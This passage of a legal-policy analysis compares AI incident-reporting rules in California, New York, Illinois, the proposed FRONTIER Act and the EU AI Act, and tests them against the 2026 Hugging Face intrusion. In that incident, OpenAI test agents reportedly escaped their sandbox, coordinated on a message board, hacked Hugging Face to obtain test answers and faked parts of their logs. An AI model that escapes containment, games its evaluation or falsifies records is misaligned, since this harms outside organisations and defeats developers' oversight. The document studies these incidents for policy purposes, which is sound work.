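The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the sponsors' first draft, from June, had already removed the requirement of actual harm. The July bill added deception and shortened developers' reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

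### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident". Under Article 3(49), this is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
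- serious harm to property or the environment

The death or serious illness of one person is enough to qualify as a serious incident under this definition. Unlike California's definition, it also covers property damage below a billion dollars and rights violations that injure nobody. It still requires a harmful result, so an escape that causes no harm does not qualify.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. This requirement will matter mainly once the other duties for these systems begin in December 2027. In draft guidance on the article, released for comment in September 2025, the European Commission interprets "indirectly" broadly. If a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor relies on that reading to choose a harmful treatment, the harm can count even though the doctor made the final decision.

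Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Article 3(49) definition does not fit this duty neatly because it refers to AI systems, while Article 55 regulates the models inside them. The Code of Practice deals with this through a test of whether the model's involvement led to the harm.

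The Code also covers some near misses. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, theft of model weights, or a model copying its own weights to another computer. They would have to report Monday's theft even if no one had been hurt yet. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that such a theft is not yet a serious incident under the act.

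### Triggers and deadlines

The deadlines vary from one day to 15, and the shorter ones do not always go with the more serious events.

| Law or bill | What triggers a report | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | An event that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | No | 72 hours |
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger |
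| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same four kinds | Yes, except for deception | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same four kinds | Yes, except for deception | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The four kinds, without the injury conditions | Only for a materialized catastrophic risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Yes | Generally 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement |
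| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Yes | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident or serious cybersecurity breach | Not for some breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the event |

The deadlines also start at different times. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe one has, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois also uses a reasonable-belief test, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act uses one too.

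The reporting deadlines in the two states could differ by several weeks. Suppose a model causes an injury, and on a Wednesday the developer finds logs that strongly suggest the model was responsible. An internal investigation confirms this three weeks later. In New York, the report would be due the Saturday after the developer found the logs. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended, and that it had 15 days from then to report it.

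A 72-hour deadline is easier to meet because the first report can be short. California and Illinois require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Under the EU Code, signatories also start with an initial report, then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

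New York may eventually require more detail, because its new AI office can issue rules on additional reporting, including information from after a critical safety incident.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack. It had turned off some safety filters for the test and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The agents reached the internet anyway and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to get the test answers. Nobody had told them to leave the environment or attack another company.

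Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, according to the broadcaster KQED. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. OpenAI (2026) later said it was working with outside advisers and two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could communicate and that 700 of them had joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

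Nobody was physically hurt, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial damage as limited. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face was real, but it was a near miss compared with the disasters these laws address.

### Did California law require a report?

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in July, and the intrusion clearly falls outside three of its four categories. The intrusion had some features of a catastrophic risk, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escaped their developer's control, but the damage was far below a billion dollars. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control require an injury.

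That leaves deception, which Arnold and Llerena examine element by element. The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, which may count as using deceptive techniques against OpenAI. But they may only have been using every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote their commentary in July, nobody outside the investigation knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's report in late August found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the case for deception considerably stronger.

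The exclusion for evaluations probably does not apply to the attack, although it happened during one. The exclusion covers only deception in evaluations designed to elicit it, which is narrower than Mission Local's summary of the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that OpenAI had planned for an attack on a real company.

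They think the hardest element to establish is that the intrusion demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". They argue that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible damage, and that this intrusion was still far from causing mass casualties. OpenAI could add that the attack did not show any increase in risk, because it was testing its models' hacking abilities and already knew they were good at it.

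There is also a good argument that the attack did demonstrate increased catastrophic risk. It showed that hundreds of agents will hack an outside company without instructions, not just that a model can hack. It also followed two of the statute's pathways to catastrophe and fell short only in the amount of harm. If such an attack does not demonstrate increased catastrophic risk, few harmless or nearly harmless events will, and the only category that can cover near misses would cover hardly any of them.

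The state took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke before METR published its finding about the faked logs. On one reading of the law, OpenAI's discovery of those logs could have started a new 15-day period, but the office does not appear to have changed its position. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the act is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

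### The same attack under other definitions

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would probably have required a report of the attack. Loss of control counted if it caused any damage to rights in money or property, and the attack imposed costs on Hugging Face. The faked logs might also have met the test for deception, which did not yet require that the deception increase catastrophic risk. The legislature's changes over those two months may therefore have determined whether the attack had to be reported to the state.

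Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is defending his own bill, but his reading is plausible. The agents did something no user had requested, and the technical controls failed, so the attack fits at least two of the four means listed in the bill. SB 1047 also would not have required proof of deception. OpenAI could still have denied that the attack demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

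Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI's duty to report would depend on whether it lost control of its agents. Arnold and Llerena warn that loss of control is hard to define and may not fit this case. OpenAI might say that it could have shut the agents down at any time. But a company cannot stop an attack if it does not know its agents are carrying one out, so a report would probably have been due within 72 hours. The version of the bill with this wording is dated July 22, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, but the June draft shows that the sponsors had already decided not to make harm a condition for reporting.

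New York's and Illinois' definitions would give the same answer as California's, because they use the same four categories.

The result in the EU depends on whether the act applied. OpenAI has signed the Code, and a cyberattack by its own agents is a natural example of a serious cybersecurity breach. But the act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relays a Euronews report, says experts therefore doubt that the act covers these tests. But a Commission representative argued that the act can apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market.

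The exemption may help OpenAI less than it seems, because only one of the two models was unreleased. Customers could already use the other, although OpenAI was testing it without its usual safety filters. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be. For example, an attack involving only unreleased models would be harder to bring under the act.

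### What OpenAI reported to the authorities

OpenAI briefed the European Commission before the public learned of its role. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission bilaterally and would provide more information. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had hacked three organizations during tests. The officials described briefings, and it is unclear whether OpenAI later filed a formal report about Hugging Face.

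OpenAI did file an incident report on another case. Between May and early July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as a message board, and some tried to exploit security flaws in the site. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had submitted the report but did not say when, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026).

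OpenAI did not formally report a third incident, RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty to report applies. OpenAI's formal report on the wiki incident does not prove that the law required one, since a company may report an incident as a precaution. Still, the different treatment of the two cases suggests that providers and the Commission do not yet share a clear threshold.

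The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for detailed information about the hacks. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as an investigation by the AI Office, again citing Euronews. When Hardwareluxx reported this, the Commission had not found a violation.

In California, the public learned the details from OpenAI and the outside investigators it gave access to. If OpenAI had voluntarily reported to the state, confidentiality rules could have kept the report from the public. The company published its first account on the day it disclosed its role, well before a 15-day deadline starting that day would have expired. The larger problem was that the voluntary disclosure was incomplete. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregular behaviour as early as May. They also agreed not to assess how well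 the company's safeguards had worked.

### Reporting events before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of the information most likely to change the authorities' understanding of the risks. This information includes unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. They would use the narrower definitions only for more burdensome disclosures.

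But their general test would be hard to apply as law, because a developer would have to guess what would surprise an official who has never seen its internal test results. It would be clearer to require a report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to another organization's computers, leaves a closed testing environment, or falsifies its activity logs. None of these requires an estimate of casualties or a finding that the model meant to deceive anyone, and all three happened in the Hugging Face case.

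The main drawback of such a list is the number of reports it could produce. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. An agency could easily read 80 short reports, but it might struggle if every blocked attempt to open a web page counted. A list should therefore cover successful escapes rather than every attempt.

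Broad reporting duties can also discourage developers from looking for incidents, since a company that searches its logs carefully will find more to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit anonymized and combined reports, and setting minimum requirements for risk assessments so that a company cannot avoid reporting by assessing risks carelessly. For events that don't need an urgent response, they would accept a short notice at first and a full account after the company has dealt with the problem.

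Both Wiener and OpenAI now think SB 53 requires too little. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 in 2024, called for a stronger SB 53 after the attack. For now, California is pursuing the company under broader laws. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that its testing created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. The first annual summary of critical safety incidents, due from January 2027, may omit the attack because it covers only incidents that meet SB 53's definition.

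## Whether developers can tell in advance what counts

A numeric definition of severe harm can be easy to apply after a disaster and still leave a developer unsure beforehand. After the attack on Hugging Face, everyone agreed that the damage was far below a billion dollars, and the dispute was about other parts of California's definition. Before a model's release, developers have no damage total to compare with the threshold, but they have to judge how severe a harm would be in order to take precautions against it.

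### Counting casualties and forecasting them

After a disaster, officials can count the dead and injured, and the total will usually be well above or well below 50. The count can take time. Hurricane Maria's official death toll in Puerto Rico stood at 64 for months, until the government raised it to 2,975 in 2018 following a university study. But both figures are above 50, so a court applying a threshold of 50 would have reached the same answer with either.

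SB 53 requires developers to assess risks before anyone is hurt, so they have to forecast harm. Suppose two competent teams estimate whether criminals could use a new model in a chemical attack. The figures in this example are invented.

| Estimate for one year | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try to use the model for an attack | 2 | 6 |
| Chance that the model supplies what a group lacked | 1% | 3% |
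| Chance that the attack then works | 5% | 15% |
| Chance that it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people | 50% | 60% |
| Expected number of catastrophic attacks | 0.0005 (one in 2,000 years) | 0.0162 (about one in 60 years) |

Team B's estimate is about 32 times Team A's, although both teams know what "more than 50 people" means. They disagree mainly about how many criminals will try and how much help those criminals need. The statute doesn't specify which of the two estimates would be a "material" risk.

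Stating the threshold as a number removes part of the disagreement but leaves most of it. If the law said "mass casualties", as SB 1047 did, Team A might take the phrase to mean several hundred victims and lower its last estimate from 50 to 20 percent. The two results would then differ by a factor of 81.

Domain lists create a different kind of uncertainty, about how officials will interpret the list. A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants knows what the tool does but may not know whether the list covers it. South Korea's ministry can resolve that doubt through its confirmation procedure, but no ministry can predict for a developer how many criminals will misuse its model.

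### From 50 casualties to levels of capability

SB 53 does not tell developers how to make this forecast. The text that AGORA reproduces requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer defines the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The legislature set the amount of harm, so in Kaplow's terms the casualty figure has its content before anyone acts. But each developer supplies much of the content of the test it runs, because it decides what a model must be able to do before that harm becomes a concern.

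Companies were already using capability thresholds before California or the EU settled its text. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that every company policy METR studied in August 2024 had them, for abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons or automating AI research. The companies therefore cannot have derived them from the figure of 50, which first appeared in SB 53 a year later.

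OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28 (OpenAI 2026), combines the company's own thresholds with the two laws. It is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of a fuller framework under the EU's Code of Practice. It uses "systemic risk" for both California's catastrophic risk and the European concept. The term includes foreseeable and material risks that a model will play a material part in a single incident causing "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in lost or damaged property.

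This wording omits the serious injuries that SB 53 counts. The word "includes" allows for them, and the definition refers more generally to "severe harm", so OpenAI may assess such risks anyway. But an employee who relied on the framework alone could conclude that an explosion that seriously injures 60 people without killing anyone is below the threshold.

OpenAI's risk categories also combine phrases from the two laws. Its description of loss of control takes the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model from the EU code, and adds California's list of crimes that a model might commit on its own. Its cyberattack category follows the EU code by including attacks that a model merely enables. This makes the category wider than the corresponding pathway in SB 53, which requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight.

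The casualty figure does not appear in the capability tiers that OpenAI uses to test models. A model reaches the second of three tiers for chemical and biological threats, for example, if it gives a person with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI measures this help against what the person could have done with the tools of 2021. That baseline predates ChatGPT, so a model's help can still count as meaningful even if another modern chatbot offers similar help. SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible information has a similar effect.

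The new framework doesn't specify which tier corresponds to a risk of more than 50 deaths. OpenAI's earlier policies addressed much larger disasters. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined catastrophic risk as a risk of "hundreds of billions of dollars" in economic damage, or of severe harm or death to many people, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm". The new framework applies parts of this approach to legal duties whose monetary threshold is at least 200 times lower than the 2023 figure, but it doesn't explain whether OpenAI lowered any of its tiers to match.

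### What makes a risk measurable

OpenAI's framework has much clearer thresholds for some categories than for others, so it also allows a rough test of whether a number in the law makes a risk easier to assess.

| Risk | Is there a casualty or dollar figure in SB 53? | Is there one in the EU Code? | OpenAI's tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | No | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | No | Threat models still under development |
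| Cyberattacks | Yes, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | No | Three tiers, described as measurable |
| Loss of control | Yes | No | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" |
| Harmful manipulation | Not a listed pathway | No | None yet |

California applies the same casualty threshold to biological and nuclear weapons, but OpenAI is much less able to assess nuclear risks. It prioritizes biological tests and says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that physical obstacles such as access to fissile material matter a great deal. A nuclear explosion could kill more than 50 people, so the threshold doesn't help answer the questions OpenAI finds difficult.

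The same figure applies to cyberattacks and loss of control, but OpenAI considers only its cyber tiers settled enough to call measurable. A tester can give a model a protected computer system and see whether it breaks in. Testing whether the model would hide its behaviour from its developer is much harder, because a model that did this successfully would look like one that hid nothing. The comparison involves one company and a few categories, but it suggests predictability depends more on whether anyone can test the dangerous ability than on whether the law includes a number. Harmful manipulation, which has neither a number in the law nor a tier at OpenAI, fits either explanation.

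Even when a tier is clearly defined, deciding whether a model has reached it requires judgment. OpenAI's automated tests measure proxies for a dangerous ability. Some results can show that a model has not reached a new tier, while others only suggest that it may have. OpenAI then considers evidence from expert testers and outside evaluators and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. That is a reasonable precaution, but a competitor with the same test results could decide differently.

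### The other companies' frameworks

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Under its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic evaluates models with a tiered system covering cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic says the document will serve SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", which suggests it will use one document to comply with several laws. The company keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice, and has said the frameworks required under the European code would build on that policy.

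Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is also organized by capability. Version 3.1, from April 2026, has "Critical" and "Tracked" Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) said the previous version sharpened the critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest safeguards, and added explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. The EU Code requires its signatories to make such decisions.

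Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts with harmful outcomes, as SB 53 does. Meta identifies catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and loss of control, develops scenarios that could lead to each, and asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one of them. SB 53 uses "materially contribute." If Meta interprets "substantially" as stricter than "materially," a model could pose a catastrophic risk under the statute without reaching the company's threshold.

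Meta lists some outcomes separately because they may be catastrophic but need more research before the company can measure them rigorously. Its framework does not yet treat them as catastrophic outcomes. This makes the framework easier to apply, since engineers have to test only for dangers they know how to test for. But the statute has no exception for foreseeable dangers that are hard to measure.

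xAI also has a Risk Management Framework. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists a version from August 20, 2025, almost six weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) counted xAI among five companies that had published and updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. It found that these frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", so a law with a casualty figure has not always led companies to use numbers of their own.

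The frameworks are similar in many ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all test for cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and loss of control. METR (2025) has published a sample framework, based mainly on the EU Code, that any developer may copy. It includes a section for estimating when a company's models will reach higher tiers. These common practices give some support to Braithwaite's view that people can learn to apply broad wording predictably, although developers may still set very different thresholds.

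### Predictable for whom

Letting developers write their own thresholds makes the law fairly predictable for them. A developer that has put a threshold in its framework knows which test results will lead to extra safeguards. It can change the threshold if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements also exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, which reduces the legal risk of an honest mistake about how dangerous a model is.

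Developers may prefer this arrangement to a more detailed law. Anthropic praised SB 53 for preserving flexibility in how companies implement safety measures. A statutory table linking test scores to casualties would make the law more predictable, but it would remove this flexibility and might soon be out of date.

People outside the company have a harder time predicting what will count. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, calls the new version an improvement but says the framework still relies on internal judgment with little external accountability. An outsider who knows the law's threshold is 50 casualties still cannot predict how Google's staff will classify the next model.

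SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In the first public dispute over compliance with the law, in February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had not followed its framework when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's Preparedness Framework. The dispute was therefore about what OpenAI had promised to do for a model in that category, which people can discuss without forecasting casualties.

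### How expert summaries describe SB 53

Several published summaries of SB 53 get its definition wrong, even though the definition contains precise numbers. The casualties or losses must be large, and they must come from a single incident "involving a frontier model doing any of" three things listed in the statute.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the harm and the pathways together as alternatives joined by "or". The first item is death or serious injury to "50 or more people" or at least $1 billion in damage, and another is that a model could evade the control of its developer or user. Jon Iwry's *SB 53: What California’s New AI Safety Law Means for Developers*, from the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, has almost the same list. It also uses the phrase "foreseeable risk", but the statute also requires the risk to be material.

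Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* makes a different mistake by describing catastrophic risks as possible outcomes with "more than fifty deaths" or over $1 billion in damage. It omits serious injuries and treats dangers such as biological weapons as examples instead of conditions. Fortune also describes the threshold as more than 50 deaths.

These differences would change which risks a developer has to assess. In the following invented cases, property damage is below $1 billion.

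| Foreseeable and material risk of this event | Statute | Future of Privacy Forum and Iwry | Brookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model attacks a chemical plant's computers on its own, seriously injuring 60 people and killing nobody | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A model evades its user's control and hurts nobody | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A fault in a model that sets drug doses kills 80 patients, without any listed pathway | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

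The second row matters most in practice. Models often depart from their instructions in small ways, and some of these departures could count as evading control. If evading control were enough to make something a catastrophic risk, a developer might have to include harmless misbehaviour in its assessments. Iwry reports that industry representatives called the definition too broad. They would have a good case if a risk could qualify through one of the pathways without meeting the casualty threshold.

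The list of definitions in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's September 2025 analysis was more accurate because it included serious injuries and gave the threshold as "more than 50 people".

Readers also misunderstand the threshold of 10^26 training operations that determines which models California's law covers. Carey counted about 25 models above 10^25 operations in 2025, so the threshold was at most ten times the computing used to train each of them. Yet Brookings wrote that no current model exceeded the threshold and that it was "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. Brookings also estimated that five to eight companies were already subject to the law, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold so far above current training runs.

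None of this proves that regulated companies misunderstand the law. These summaries are for general readers, and a large developer's lawyers will read the statute. OpenAI's mention of "fatalities" is more worrying because it appears in the company's own compliance document, but OpenAI left its definition open-ended. The mistakes may matter more to an engineer who has read only a summary and wants to know whether a concern qualifies for whistleblower protection.

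The summaries reported the figures more accurately than the rest of the definition. Even the four inaccurate ones got the number 50 at least roughly right, and they mostly confused what to count and how the parts fit together. The definition runs to about 130 words and puts the pathways after both kinds of harm, so a reader can easily lose track of which conditions must all be met. In Diver's terms, the number is transparent but the text is not very accessible. A legislature could fix much of this by numbering the conditions in a list and adding an example of a risk that meets only some of them.

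Mistakes in summarizing a precise threshold are at least easy to spot, since anyone can check whether the law says "50 or more" or "more than 50". If experts summarized the EU's "significant impact on the Union market" differently, it would be harder to show that one of them was wrong.

### "Severe risk" in OpenAI's proposal to Congress

OpenAI has also proposed a federal law that relies on a severity term without defining it. Its blueprint of June 2, 2026, would require frontier developers to evaluate and reduce "severe risks", would protect employees who report them, and would preserve companies' liability for "severe harms". In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary on the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) argues that the missing definition weakens all three measures.

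Five days earlier, OpenAI had published its governance framework, which included the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. The blueprint also says that the laws of California, New York and Illinois should be the foundation for federal legislation, so Congress could copy their definition of catastrophic risk. A policy proposal also does not need finished statutory language.

Copying that definition would solve only part of the problem, because the blueprint also calls for companies to evaluate progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of further AI. This process might be dangerous for years before it hurts anyone, and it is not one of the pathways in the state laws. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure either recursive self-improvement or loss of control. The blueprint calls for a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation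 (CAISI), to develop such methods with the companies. Khan warns that whoever sets the benchmark will in effect decide what counts as dangerous.

An undefined term is particularly risky for employees. Suppose an engineer discovers that a model designs most of the tests for its successor and that nobody checks its work. Under SB 53, she can at least ask whether this could contribute to more than 50 casualties through a model that evades control. Under the blueprint, she would have to guess whether a judge would later call it a "severe risk", and she might have lost her job by then. The blueprint would also protect reports of "safety failures", which might cover her case, but Khan notes that it defines none of its categories precisely enough for a retaliation case.

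Khan observes that the blueprint's liability provision refers to the severity of the harm, while other liability rules usually depend on conduct, such as whether a company was negligent. This adds to developers' difficulty, because even a careful company cannot always control how bad an accident becomes. If two companies made the same careless mistake, and one injured three people while the other injured 300, liability based on severity alone could apply only to the second. The blueprint leaves open whether a company would also have to be at fault.

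Congress could enact the vague term and let an agency define it later, but this can take years. Khan cites a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, the United States still had no settled definition of which incidents qualify. The blueprint's term "critical safety incident" could lead to a similar delay.

The wording would also affect the laws developers already follow. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks". Khan expects that phrase to cause years of litigation unless Congress defines it carefully. If Congress displaced SB 53 before CAISI finished its methods, developers would lose a definition they have already built into their frameworks and have no replacement yet.

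## What a regulator must prove

A law's definition of severe harm identifies the risks it covers, and a separate duty sets out what developers must do about them. An authority has to prove a breach of that duty, so laws with similar definitions can differ greatly in how easy they are to enforce. For example, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have the same casualty and dollar thresholds. To enforce SB 53, California would mostly compare a company's conduct with its published promises, whereas the FRONTIER Act's main test requires weighing a model's benefits against its dangers.

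### Four duties

| Duty | What the authority must prove | Main evidence | Likely defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it (SB 53) | A large developer made a commitment in its framework and did not keep it | The framework, internal records, whistleblowers | The wording was ambiguous, or the commitment did not apply to this model |
| Avoid unreasonable risk of critical harm (SB 1047) | The model posed such a risk when the developer released it | Test records, audit reports, expert witnesses | The benefits justified the risk, or the same information was already public |
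| Assess and mitigate systemic risk (EU Article 55) | The provider intentionally or negligently failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk of a covered model | Company documents, the Commission's own tests | The risk was not systemic, or other precautions were adequate |
| Keep expected benefits above catastrophic risk (FRONTIER Act) | The risk outweighs the benefits | Reports by licensed private verifiers | Higher estimates of the benefits or lower estimates of the risk |

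Under SB 53's penalty section, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, a large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or does not comply with its own framework. The state can therefore punish a broken commitment without estimating how many people the model might have killed. It must address severity if it accuses a company of lying about catastrophic risk, because it must first establish what the risk was. The company then has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An analysis for the California Legislature lists this defence among the bill's late changes.

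The section applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no fine under this section.

Senate Bill No. 1047 would have given the attorney general a much harder case to prove. The state could have challenged a release before anybody was hurt, but it would have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable. The evidence would have been mostly forecasts, and the two sides could have found experts who disagreed as widely as Team A and Team B did about the chemical attack.

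To improve the evidence, the bill would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, hire an independent auditor every year, and have a senior officer sign a statement of compliance. It also listed factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how its safety protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. A developer could therefore have defended itself by showing that its protocol was as good as its competitors', even if the whole industry was careless. But the ban on release depended on the risk itself, so a developer as careful as its competitors could still have violated it.

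New York's original RAISE Act also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The amended act instead requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them, as California does.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods and to assess and mitigate "possible" systemic risks. Because the risks need only be "possible", the Commission can show that a provider ignored one without showing that the harm was likely. Poor mitigation is harder to prove, since the act doesn't specify how much risk may remain. The Commission would need to explain why a provider's filters or access limits were inadequate, and the provider could answer with its own risk estimates.

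### Benefits and risks in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act weighs a model's benefits against its risks but sets no upper limit on risk, so a very dangerous model could pass. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $1 trillion and it has a 5 percent chance of contributing to an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 50,000 deaths. If the authority values a life at $10 million, the expected loss is $500 billion, and the model passes. A regulator who thought this risk intolerable would have to dispute the estimates to block the model.

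Private verifiers, rather than courts, would usually apply this test. The House of Representatives' text requires developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years to hire a licensed verifier, who decides whether the company's precautions are adequate and recommends corrections. A company faces fines of up to $1 million a day if it denies the verifier access, fails to submit a required report or misrepresents its response. The bill sets no fine for failing the test, and a company that openly rejected the verifier's advice might not owe one.

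The government's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which is broader than the word "imminent" suggests. A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of harm, so a risk can be "present" years before a disaster. At a hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

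A company that disobeyed an order could face a fine of $10 million a day, and someone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. A court deciding those fines could not reconsider whether a final order was valid, so the authority would have to prove only that the company had disobeyed it.

### A skipped risk assessment

Suppose a large developer sells a frontier model in California and Europe. In its framework, the developer promises to test for biological weapons risk before every major release. The launch team falls behind schedule and skips the test, but the model hurts nobody.

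In California, the attorney general has to show that the company is a large frontier developer, that its framework promised a particular test for the release, and that nobody ran it. A gap in the test logs or a message from an employee could prove the last point. Most of the argument would be about what the framework promised, since the company might say that the model was a minor update or that an earlier model's test covered it.

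Showing that the model was harmless would not be a defence, though it might persuade the court to impose a smaller penalty. The good-faith exception would not help either, because it applies to statements, not broken commitments. If the company had also claimed in a published report that it ran the test, the state could seek another penalty for the false statement.

The state would have little case if the framework had never promised the test, because SB 53 would then require the company to follow a weaker plan, which it would have done. The state could still argue that the framework lacked the detail to explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk, but that is harder to prove than a missed test.

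The Commission could act regardless of what the company promised, because Article 55 itself requires a risk assessment. It would have to show that the model belongs in the systemic-risk category, which the presumption based on training compute makes easier to prove, and that the company intentionally or negligently failed to assess a possible systemic risk. A company that signed the Code of Practice would also struggle to argue that biological weapons risk is not systemic, because the Code requires every signatory to examine that risk.

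A company that had not signed could argue that older models give the same help, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. It could also claim to have assessed the risk another way, perhaps through a literature review, and the Commission would have to explain why that was inadequate. The Commission can demand documents and test the model, but its test would show only what the model can do. To learn what the company did before release, the Commission would need the company's records or a witness.

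The two laws would differ even more if the company had run a biological test but finished it in an hour. In California, that test might satisfy a framework that promised only to "evaluate biological capabilities." The Commission could object to a poor test because EU law requires state-of-the-art methods.

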